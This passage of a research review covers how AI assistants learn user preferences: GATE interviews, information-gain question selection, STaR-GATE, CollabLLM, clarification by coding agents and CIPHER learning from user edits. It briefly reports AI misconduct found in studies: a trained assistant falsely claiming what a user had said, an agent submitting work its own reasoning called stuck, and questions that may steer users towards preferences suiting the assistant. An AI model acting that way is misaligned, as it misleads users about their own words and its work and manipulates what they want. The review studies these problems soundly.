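s is everything the user supplies, such as a prompt or a set of answers, and C(s) is the effort it took, for example in words typed. The function f gives the user's decisions, f̂(s) gives the model's predictions based on s, and A is the average disagreement between the two. The weights α and β determine how much extra accuracy justifies extra effort. α should be high for someone choosing an article to read over lunch, and β should be high for someone setting rules that a program will apply thousands of times.

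GATE does not calculate this trade-off for each user. In the experiment, each method had five minutes, so the researchers could compare accuracy directly. They asked about effort separately.

The GATE paper uses two distinctions to place GATE among older methods. The first is whether a method is passive, collecting everything from the user in one go, or interactive, adapting its questions to earlier answers. The second is whether it accepts only labelled examples ("I would read this one, but not that one") or accepts free text.

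| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Supervised learning: the user labels a set of examples | Active learning: the system picks the next example to label from a fixed pool |
| **Free text** | Prompting: the user writes a description | GATE: the model writes its own questions, and the user replies freely |

Li and colleagues tried three question policies:

- **Generated examples:** the model invents a case for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine.
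- **Yes-or-no questions:** the model asks about something more general, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- **Open questions:** the model asks, for example, what the user's hobbies are and why they enjoy them.

An invented example is concrete and may raise something the user had not considered. An open question can reveal much more, but it may be too broad to answer easily. In trials of unrestricted conversation, the model started repeating itself or lost track of the task.

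### The experiment

Li and colleagues preregistered the study, publicly recording their planned experiments and analyses in advance. They recruited 388 English speakers in the United States and assigned between 19 and 31 of them to each combination of method and subject. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, conducted the interviews. Its instructions were to ask the most informative question it could, avoid topics it had already covered, and keep the question short and free of jargon.

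After the interview, each participant made yes-or-no decisions about a fixed set of new cases in one of three domains:

- **Article recommendation:** would they like to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles?
- **Email validation:** does each of 54 strings look like a well-formed email address?
- **Moral reasoning:** is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations?

The email task mainly tests what people believe about a format, so it is less about preferences in the usual sense than the other two tasks.

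GPT-4 then read the transcript and estimated the probability that the participant had said yes to each case. Li and colleagues compared these predictions with GPT-4's guesses before any interview, and with its predictions from paragraphs other participants had written about their own preferences. For articles, they added two comparison groups. One labelled articles picked at random from a collection of 160,000. The other labelled articles from 15 clusters in rotation, a form of active learning that aims for variety.

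The score for each case was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the score was 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much the score had improved on average after each minute of the interview, compared with no interview. They then plotted this improvement against time and measured the area under the curve, which rewards methods that learn quickly. In an invented example, one method improves the score by 0.08 after a minute and stays at 0.10 from the second minute on, while another climbs steadily by 0.02 a minute. Both reach 0.10 by the end of five minutes, but the areas are 0.43 and 0.25.

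### Where interviewing helped

The benefit depended on the domain:

| Domain | Compared with no interview | Compared with a written paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three policies significantly better | Open questions significantly better |
| Email validation | Only generated examples significantly better | Open questions significantly better |
| Stealing bread | All three policies significantly better | No significant difference |

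For articles, open questions also significantly outperformed both ways of labelling examples. This is the most convincing result, because people's interests vary widely and a few general answers can cover many articles.

The email result needs more caution. Participants' written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information did, which explains part of GATE's lead over writing. The drop could be chance, but some participants had also described their own views wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

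The advantage was also smaller at the end of the five minutes. In a revised version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that GATE was still generally ahead by then, but not always by a statistically significant amount. They conclude that predictions based on the interviews became good sooner and then levelled off, so further questions may not have been worthwhile. For an assistant that needs to start work, the early gain is probably more useful.

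Participants rated from 1 to 7 how mentally demanding their method was. They generally found interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. Once they saw the test cases, their average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread.

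### What newer models changed

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later tests show that a more capable model is not automatically a better interviewer. In their 2025 version, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, make the predictions from the original transcripts. Open questions still beat every alternative for articles, but the email results were weaker because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. One participant said an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 had predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o had not.

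They also tried Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the interviewer in the article task. It did about as well as GPT-4 overall but tended to keep asking about the first interest a user mentioned. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether running could help people prepare for emergencies.

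*PrefDisco* (2025) tested whether 21 models could discover a simulated user's preferences before answering a question. In 29.0% of model-task combinations, asking questions led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer would have. Models could take up to five turns but asked only 1.48 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445), though this does not prove that more questions would have helped the others. GATE's interviewer, by contrast, had to keep asking until time ran out.

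### Choosing the next question by expected information gain

GATE tells the model to ask an informative question but does not check that it has. A system can instead estimate how informative each possible question is, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible goals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

H = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + ...)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

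Suppose the writer who asked for help with a section is equally likely to want it shorter, better argued, grammatically correct or translated. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits. The assistant could ask, "Should the content stay the same?" A "yes" leaves correcting the grammar and translating, and a "no" leaves shortening and improving the argument. Either way, two equally likely goals remain, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the question yields 1 bit of information.

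If the assistant asks, "Do you want a translation?", the answer will be "yes" one time in four, and that identifies the goal. Otherwise three goals remain, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the question yields about 0.81 bits of information.

When the goals have unequal probabilities, the best question splits the probability most evenly, regardless of how many goals are on each side. In the earlier example, after the assistant saw the reviewer's comment, it gave the argument a probability of 0.77, shortening 0.16 and grammar 0.06. Asking about the argument would yield about 0.77 bits of information, asking about length 0.64 and asking about grammar 0.35.

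Unlike the value of information, information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty, even one that would not change what the assistant does. Suppose the writer wants a section shortened for one of two journals that have the same word limit. Asking which journal could yield a full bit of information without changing the edit. Information gain can therefore rank questions, but it cannot show whether any of them is worth interrupting the writer to ask.

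### When the answers are unreliable

The even-split rule assumes that each goal determines the answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula that also works without this assumption. The expected gain is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the goal were known.

They illustrate it with a game in which a model has to identify a person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits beforehand but only 0.17 on average once the person's identity is known, so the question yields 0.80 bits of information. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" starts with a similar entropy, 0.89 bits. But someone who knew the person's identity would usually still have to guess the answer, so 0.88 bits remain and the question yields only 0.01.

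Asking the writer to choose between a dry and a vivid opening can yield just as little if they have no settled view.

### Active preference inference

Because no one can list every possible question, practical systems let a language model propose a few and then calculate which is best. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) applied this method to 150 simplified shopping tasks. Each task had ten similar products, such as phone cases, and a customer who wanted one of them. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged which answers would be consistent with each product's description. The system asked the question expected to leave the least uncertainty (entropy) about which product the customer wanted, ruled out the products that did not fit the reply, and repeated the process.

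After three questions, this method found the right product more often than two simpler uses of GPT-4 did after four. One of these asked questions in the role of a seller, and the other first reasoned in words about what to ask. Identifying one of ten equally likely products takes about 3.3 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one, so no method could reliably find the right product in three questions. The advantage held when the researchers gave partial credit for a similar product. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) includes this kind of shopping assistant in a broader model of how people experiment and ask questions, and again finds that more informative questions make the assistant more likely to find the preferred product.

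The ten-product list makes the task much easier than most requests. GPT-4 also simulated the customer, who always had one target in mind and never lost interest.

### Active task disambiguation

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, removed the need for a fixed list. They call a request ambiguous if some of the solutions that meet its stated requirements would be unacceptable to the user. Their system handles such a request in a loop:

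1. It generates a varied sample of solutions that meet the requirements so far.
2. It generates several candidate questions.
3. It works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one.
4. It asks the question whose answers divide the sample most evenly.
5. It adds the user's reply to the requirements and starts again.

Kobalczyk and colleagues prove that, among questions with the same number of possible answers, the most informative one divides the solutions evenly among its answers, provided all solutions are equally likely and the user answers truthfully. A question with more possible answers can yield more information. For example, the system could list every solution and ask the user to pick one, but the user would have to examine them all. The method's formula therefore subtracts a penalty for the effort of answering from the information gain, although the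 experiments used the same penalty for every question.

The first test of the method used a ten-question version of Twenty Questions, with 15 animals as targets. Questions selected this way led to the right animal sooner than questions the model chose unaided. Treating all sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, because the animals the model rated most likely were not necessarily the ones the other player had in mind.

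The second test used programming problems, where running the code gives near-certain answers. The system could propose a test for the user to confirm or reject, such as one requiring a function to return zero for an empty list, or it could propose an input and ask for the correct output. Choosing questions by information gain led to more accurate programs on both benchmarks after four questions. A reference program answered the questions in place of a user, so the experiment does not measure how much work they would be for a person.

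In both tests, the advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5-turbo, the less capable of the two OpenAI models. It may be smaller still for the strongest models of 2026.

### What makes the calculation work

Choudhury and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o still needed the help. They ran the full Twenty Questions game with 100 targets in each of three categories, and another model answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target with different methods.

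| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Reasoned in words, then wrote one | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Picked the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Used full expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Used full gain, without checking guesses against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows how much the method depends on tracking the user's answers. GPT-4o regularly proposed targets that contradicted earlier answers, and the full method filtered them out. Without this filter, the calculation often did worse than asking directly, because it chose questions to separate targets the user had already ruled out.

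Choudhury and colleagues also had models ask simulated users five multiple-choice questions about their taste in film before recommending ten films. Choosing questions by information gain again led to better-rated recommendations than asking directly, but the gap was smaller than with animals. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer, without allowing for noise, was no better than asking directly. Tastes are vaguer than animals, and it is harder for a model to predict how someone with a given taste would answer.

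Knowing which preferences go together can help more than choosing each question cleverly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system for users with no history. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together, for example that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. One answer from a new user then changes its estimates of many other preferences, including ones it never asks about. It uses information gain to choose up to five questions.

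Across medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, CAPE's answers matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model that had learned to ask by trial and error. Most of the improvement came from the learned correlations, and adapting the questions saved about one more question per conversation. However, such a system needs other people's data and may misjudge someone with an unusual combination of preferences.

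Researchers can also train a language model to imitate the questions such a calculation would choose. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) did this but found no comparable transfer to tasks left out of training.

Nearly all of this later evidence comes from simulated users. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether simulated users could stand in for people by having GPT-4 play the participants. The simulations predicted well which methods worked best with people in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but predicted poorly in the task about moral judgements.

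### Do questions create the preferences they find?

Every method so far assumes that users have their preferences before they are asked. If people partly construct their preferences when asked, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, a question could change the preferences it is meant to reveal. GATE's score could then be misleading, because it measures agreement with decisions that people made after the interview. An interview that pushed them towards more predictable decisions would look more accurate.

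Wording can affect what people say they prefer. In an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers trained all participants in the same way and changed only the question they asked when collecting preferences. To make the data easier to learn from, they worded the question to encourage answers that fitted a particular mathematical model of preference. An algorithm that used this model then learned near-optimal behaviour more often from these answers than from a control group's. Each condition had only nine people, and the task was very different from everyday requests to an assistant.

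One of the Mixtral interviews shows how the effect might arise in conversation. The fan of post-apocalyptic fiction said they had never looked into what such stories might teach about emergency shelters or food storage, but added that "it sound interesting". An assistant could record this as an interest in emergency planning, when the user may only have been polite about its suggestion. The experts in the Lumière study made a similar mistake when they took users' responses to their advice as evidence of the users' goals.

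Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing, for each test case, the proportion of people who said yes after an interview with the proportion who did so after writing a paragraph. They found no sign of a shift, which is some evidence that the interviews did not push everyone in the same direction. But the comparison group had also just put its preferences into words, which may have changed them. Group averages would also hide changes that made individuals more consistent with their own answers, if those changes went in different directions for different people.

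Participants could also reread their transcripts while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it differed from what they had said, but could not check whether they did. Some of the agreement may therefore come from participants wanting to be consistent with their earlier answers. A stronger test would record people's decisions before the interview and again some days later. It would also include a group that made the same decisions without describing its preferences.

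Simulated users are little help with this problem. Most have a fixed profile that no question can change, and more talkative ones can be too suggestible. When Bose and colleagues let their simulated users elaborate on their answers, the model trained by trial and error began making false claims about what the user had said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

Even if questions shape preferences, this is not always a fault. GATE's participants reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, especially about email addresses and stealing bread. Someone who changes their mind after considering a relevant case may endorse the new view more firmly than the first. A neutral alternative is also hard to find, because writing a prompt makes people commit to a description and showing them a draft draws their attention to its contents.

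The effect is more worrying when the user would reject the new preference on reflection, or when that preference mainly suits the assistant or its maker. It matters more for questions of taste than for facts that don't depend on the conversation, such as a journal's word limit. When asking about taste, an assistant could mention both alternatives ("Do you want this more formal, more personal, or neither?") and check the answer against a concrete example before treating it as a lasting preference.

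## Assistants trained to ask: STaR-GATE, CollabLLM and coding agents

GATE's interviewer asked questions because it was instructed to. Without such instructions, language models usually pick one reading of a request and answer it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on questions that annotators had labelled as ambiguous or clear. GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

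### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers shape a chatbot's manner largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a conversation and choose the best of several possible next replies, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this puts questions at a disadvantage. Raters compare a complete answer with a question that hasn't helped anyone yet, so they tend to prefer the answer even if it assumes too much.

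Suppose ten people type "help me with this section". Six want it shorter and four want a stronger argument. One reply shortens the section, and another asks which they want. The six who wanted cuts will prefer the first reply, so a majority vote favours guessing. But if all ten could answer the question and see the next reply, they would all get the right edit, compared with only six from guessing.

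Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, but some evidence supports it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites *Grounding or Guesswork?* (2023), which found that RLHF was associated with fewer follow-up questions. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant wrote the code immediately and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as removing common words. In the other, the assistant first asked about the user's requirements. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the first reply. Both replies scored zero for task success, the first because its code was wrong and the second because it contained no code yet.

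Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that the text models first learn from may contain few clarifying questions. Both explanations could be true, but the rating procedure is easier to change than that text.

Zhang and colleagues delayed the rating until after the next exchange. For each ambiguous question, they simulated several users who wanted different answers. If the model asked for clarification, each simulated user replied and the model then answered. The researchers ranked the candidate replies by how many users got the answer they wanted, and ties went to answering directly so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly. Across three small models, this improved F1, which here measures how well the final answers matched the ones users expected, by 4–5% over training on ordinary ratings. The questions were short and factual, so useful clarifications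 were much simpler than they would be for an essay or a program.

### STaR-GATE: rewarding questions that lead to a better answer

STaR-GATE combines GATE with the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method in which a model learns from its own successful attempts at reasoning. It uses three language models. The Questioner is the assistant in training, the Roleplayer plays a user with a hidden profile, and the Oracle can read the profile. One round of training works as follows:

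1. The Oracle reads a task and a profile and writes a "gold" answer tailored to that user.
2. The Questioner sees only the task. It holds ten separate practice conversations with the Roleplayer, each with up to three questions.
3. The system scores each conversation by how much it helps to predict the gold answer, and keeps the best one.
4. The Questioner trains on the questions in that conversation and on an answer it writes after reading the conversation.

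The reward for a conversation s about a task t is:

log p(g | t, s)

Here g is the gold answer, and p is the probability that the original, untrained Questioner would write it after reading the task and the conversation. Suppose the task is to suggest a pasta recipe and the hidden user is vegetarian. A question that reveals this makes a gold answer about aubergines more probable, so the reward rises. A question about the size of the user's kitchen would probably change the reward very little.

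Andukuri and colleagues used 500 everyday requests and 100 invented profiles for training, and another 50 requests and 10 profiles for testing. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, was the Questioner, and GPT-4 was the Oracle. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of the test tasks. With other models playing the user, the highest figures were 65% and 62%, so some of the skill depended on the model that played the user in training.

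The trained model improved partly by asking better questions and partly by learning to use what the user told it. When the original model wrote answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate rose to only 57% after two rounds and fell back to 50% after the third. Step 4 matters because a version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Training directly on the gold answers also failed, because the model learned to mention personal details that the user had never revealed.

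The gold answers are a weakness. One profile describes Zara, an astrophysicist who sails and exchanges letters with an anonymous stranger. Her gold answer about preparing for a job interview compares unexpected questions to "the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A question that revealed those letters would probably earn a higher reward, though it would do little to help a real applicant. GPT-4 also judged the final answers, so it may have favoured such personalisation. Andukuri and colleagues did not test the trained model with people.

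### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what happens next

CollabLLM does not require the assistant to ask anything. It gives each possible reply a score that depends on how the rest of the conversation might go, so a question, a draft or a suggestion can all earn a high score. For a whole conversation, the score is:

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a known target, for example by running a program's tests. Length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty per token. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, CollabLLM simulates several continuations and averages R over them. Wu and colleagues call this average the multiturn-aware reward. They usually simulated only the next two turns to save computation.

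An invented example shows why this can teach a model both when to ask and when not to. Leaving out interactivity, suppose a correct guess scores 0.8, a wrong guess followed by corrections scores 0.1, and asking first scores 0.7. If the guess is right half the time, guessing averages 0.45 and asking is better. If it is right 90% of the time, guessing averages 0.73 and asking is slightly worse. This is Horvitz's comparison between acting and asking, except that the utilities come from simulated conversations.

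Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask follow-up questions. The table gives results for a version that learned from pairs of better and worse replies during the simulations.

| Simulated task | Measure | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
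| Writing a document | Similarity to a target article (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code | Programs passing their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Results improved modestly in absolute terms. Interactivity rose more sharply, from 46 to 92 out of 100 on the writing task, but the model was rewarded directly for interactivity.

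On questions labelled ambiguous or clear, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for unnecessary clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Training made it more willing to ask and somewhat better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

Wu and colleagues then tested the assistants with 201 people recruited online. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, story or personal statement, answered preparatory questions and wrote the document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. The version told to ask questions was the slowest, and one of its users complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

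One participant said CollabLLM's questions raised things they had never considered. Another complained that it asked for information they had already given. Ratings of the original model fell in the middle of the conversation, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. This supports the idea that questions become more valuable as a conversation continues. However, participants were paid and had to complete eight turns, so the study couldn't show how many people would have given up when asked a question.

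### Simulated users are too easy to please

STaR-GATE and CollabLLM both train against a simulated user that normally has a definite goal and never loses patience. Training can therefore underestimate the burden a question places on a real user. CollabLLM's length penalty accounts for reading and typing, but not for the annoyance of being interrupted or the difficulty of answering without a settled view.

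Comparisons with people confirm much of this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real users and asked more questions. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an assistant that does well in simulation may serve some groups worse than others.

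The most direct evidence on training comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a person. Another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In a study, 283 people saw two assistants' replies side by side at each turn and chose the better one.

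Training with the role-playing model made no measurable difference, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. Training with the simulator that had learned from real messages raised this to 58.1%. More realistic openings and personalities for the role-player helped on a separate benchmark but did not close the gap. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, and more fluent messages are not necessarily more like a real user's.

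This seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator and still did better with real people. But Suh and colleagues did not repeat the CollabLLM experiment, since the two studies used different assistants, rewards and simulators. Their participants also judged replies one turn at a time, which Zhang and colleagues think undervalues questions. Training with role-played users can probably work, but a high score in simulation is weak evidence that the assistant has become better at helping real people.

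Simulated users may be more useful for comparing finished assistants than for training new ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave simulators profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, and the simulators' ratings of assistants agreed fairly well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.7). A simulator can rank two assistants correctly even if it rates both too highly. During training, however, an assistant can learn to exploit whatever makes its simulated user unusually easy to please. Assistance games, which treat the user's goal as a hidden reward, are another remedy for short-sighted training, but they also need a model of how users behave.

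### Coding agents that guess

A coding agent edits files and runs programs with little supervision, so it can do a lot of work based on a wrong guess before anyone notices. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missing details using 500 real reports of software problems. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, removing much of the technical detail. Agents worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user who had read the full report.

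When the researchers required agents to ask, success rates rose by up to 74% compared with working from the short reports alone. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, while the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The models did not ask without explicit instructions, and telling them to ask when necessary was not enough, because most struggled to tell complete reports from incomplete ones.

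Agents did not always use the answers they received. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the faulty files were, then searched for them anyway. It solved 52% of the problems where it asked for locations and 55% of those where it did not. These were different problems, so asking may not have caused the difference, but it did waste the user's effort.

Newer agents still perform much worse when details are missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before starting. A second model checked the client's replies for accuracy. The table shows how many finished programs passed every test.

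| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss for both models. Much of the remaining loss came from agents stopping too soon. Across nine models, agents ended the conversation when the client had fully explained, on average, only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request, although the agents could ask unlimited questions and were instructed to settle important details. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

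Real clients would probably be less helpful, because they have no model checking their answers. The checking model sent back the simulated client's first draft for 561 of 4,418 questions, and about half of those drafts were wrong.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks, half software problems and half database queries, and put three to five gaps in each that an agent could not fill by searching or sensible guessing. For example, a query might ask for "quick" pit stops without defining "quick" in seconds. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

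Trinh and colleagues measured recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about) and precision (the share of its questions that concerned a real gap). The table shows three of the four models they tested. A task counts as a success if the agent solved it in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and model | Success with all details | Success when it had to ask | Gaps asked about | Questions about a real gap |
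|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

These agents, from early 2026, did not reliably ask at the right moments. On the software tasks they missed about two-thirds of the gaps, and roughly half or more of their questions were irrelevant. The fall in success looks especially steep because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps, it would notice all four only 41% of the time. With everyday requests, an assistant can often miss a gap and still succeed, because some of its guesses turn out to be right.

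The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 rarely detected that anything was missing and proceeded confidently. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway. Better detection of ambiguity would help GPT-5.4 more than Claude Opus 4.6, which needs to act on the problems it already identifies.

Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not inspect the database, it asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could do both. But Li, Wang and colleagues found that agents did worse when they alternated between asking and coding than when they asked only before coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers.

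The two findings are compatible, because agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the existing files before asking. It makes sense for an agent to inspect the files, ask about the important choices, and then build. Late questions will sometimes be unavoidable, and the agent then has to revise its list of requirements and any code that depended on the old assumption.

Training can improve the timing of questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap in the information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The model's questions became more precise, and it found more of the gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software problems, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something general about noticing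 missing information.

### What happens in actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from ordinary work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users were also more likely to let it act without their approval at each step, so they seem to have moved from checking every action to stepping in when something went wrong.

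A model sorted the reasons for a sample of these stops. Of the times Claude Code stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of those cases the agent probably should have asked, but others involved ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented.

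We would expect an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty to ask more questions on harder tasks. That pattern does not show that individual questions were necessary, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. To find out, researchers would need to know whether each answer changed what the agent did, and which unasked questions would have prevented later corrections.

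Later usage data suggest that coding agents should mainly ask users what to do, not how to do it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent that asked about every file name or command would mostly be returning decisions that users had been content to delegate. Users usually decide for themselves what the program should do and what counts as finished. A wrong guess about either can spoil all the actions that follow, and each prompt set off about ten on average.

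## CIPHER: learning preferences from a user's edits

People often fix an unsatisfactory draft themselves. Someone who deletes "I hope this email finds you well" shows the assistant something about their taste, and this takes no extra effort because they would have made the change anyway. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that what users state outright is often highly informative, but they state little, so many systems rely on preferences inferred from behaviour. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested whether a language model could infer preferences from edits and need fewer corrections over time.

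### PRELUDE: a draft, an edit and a cost

Gao and colleagues call their setting PRELUDE. In each round, the user gives the assistant a task with some context, such as notes for an email. The assistant guesses the user's preference from earlier rounds and writes a draft, which the user edits if necessary. The edit distance for the round is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. The assistant tries to keep the total edit distance over all rounds as low as possible.

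Edit distance is only a rough measure of effort. Deleting a paragraph takes a second but may count as 100 changes, while replacing a word can take minutes of thought and count as one.

PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives all the edits in a round, and that a short description can capture it. The preference may depend on the context, since the same person may want an informal email to a friend and a formal one to a manager.

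### From an edit to a written preference

CIPHER is the algorithm that Gao and colleagues designed for this setting. It works as follows:

1. It converts the new task into a vector, a list of numbers representing the text, and finds the earlier tasks with the most similar vectors. The experiments used the nearest one or the nearest five.
2. If it has retrieved several tasks, a language model combines the preferences stored with them into one short phrase.
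3. The assistant writes a draft with that phrase in its instructions.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance is above a set limit, the language model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the phrase it used for the draft.
6. It stores the phrase with the task's vector.

In an invented example, Ana asks the assistant to tell a colleague when a report will be ready.

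- **Draft:** "Dear Sam, I am writing to inform you that the report will be ready on Thursday. Kind regards, Ana"
- **Edited version:** "Hi Sam, the report will be ready on Thursday. Ana"

Ana has replaced one word and deleted nine, so the edit distance in words is 10. The model might describe the preference as "informal, brief, no formal closing". A week later, Ana wants to tell another colleague that a meeting has moved. CIPHER retrieves the email about the report, and the new draft begins "Hi Jo, the meeting is now at three." If Ana sends it unchanged, the edit distance is zero and CIPHER stores the same phrase again.

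Ana's edit may reflect a preference for keeping all emails short, a style Ana uses only with colleagues, or haste. Combining the phrases from five earlier tasks reduces the influence of any one unusual phrase, provided those tasks are similar.

### Fewer corrections from a simulated user

Gao and colleagues ran 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 served as both the assistant and the simulated user. The user had a different hidden preference for each of five kinds of document and four kinds of email. For example, it wanted summaries of Wikipedia pages to be brief, with bullet points, and emails about personal problems to be informal, with no closing. The assistant was not told which kind of document or email it was working on. The simulated user first judged whether a draft was acceptable and edited it only if it was not, because GPT-4 always changed something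 when asked to edit directly.

The table shows the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
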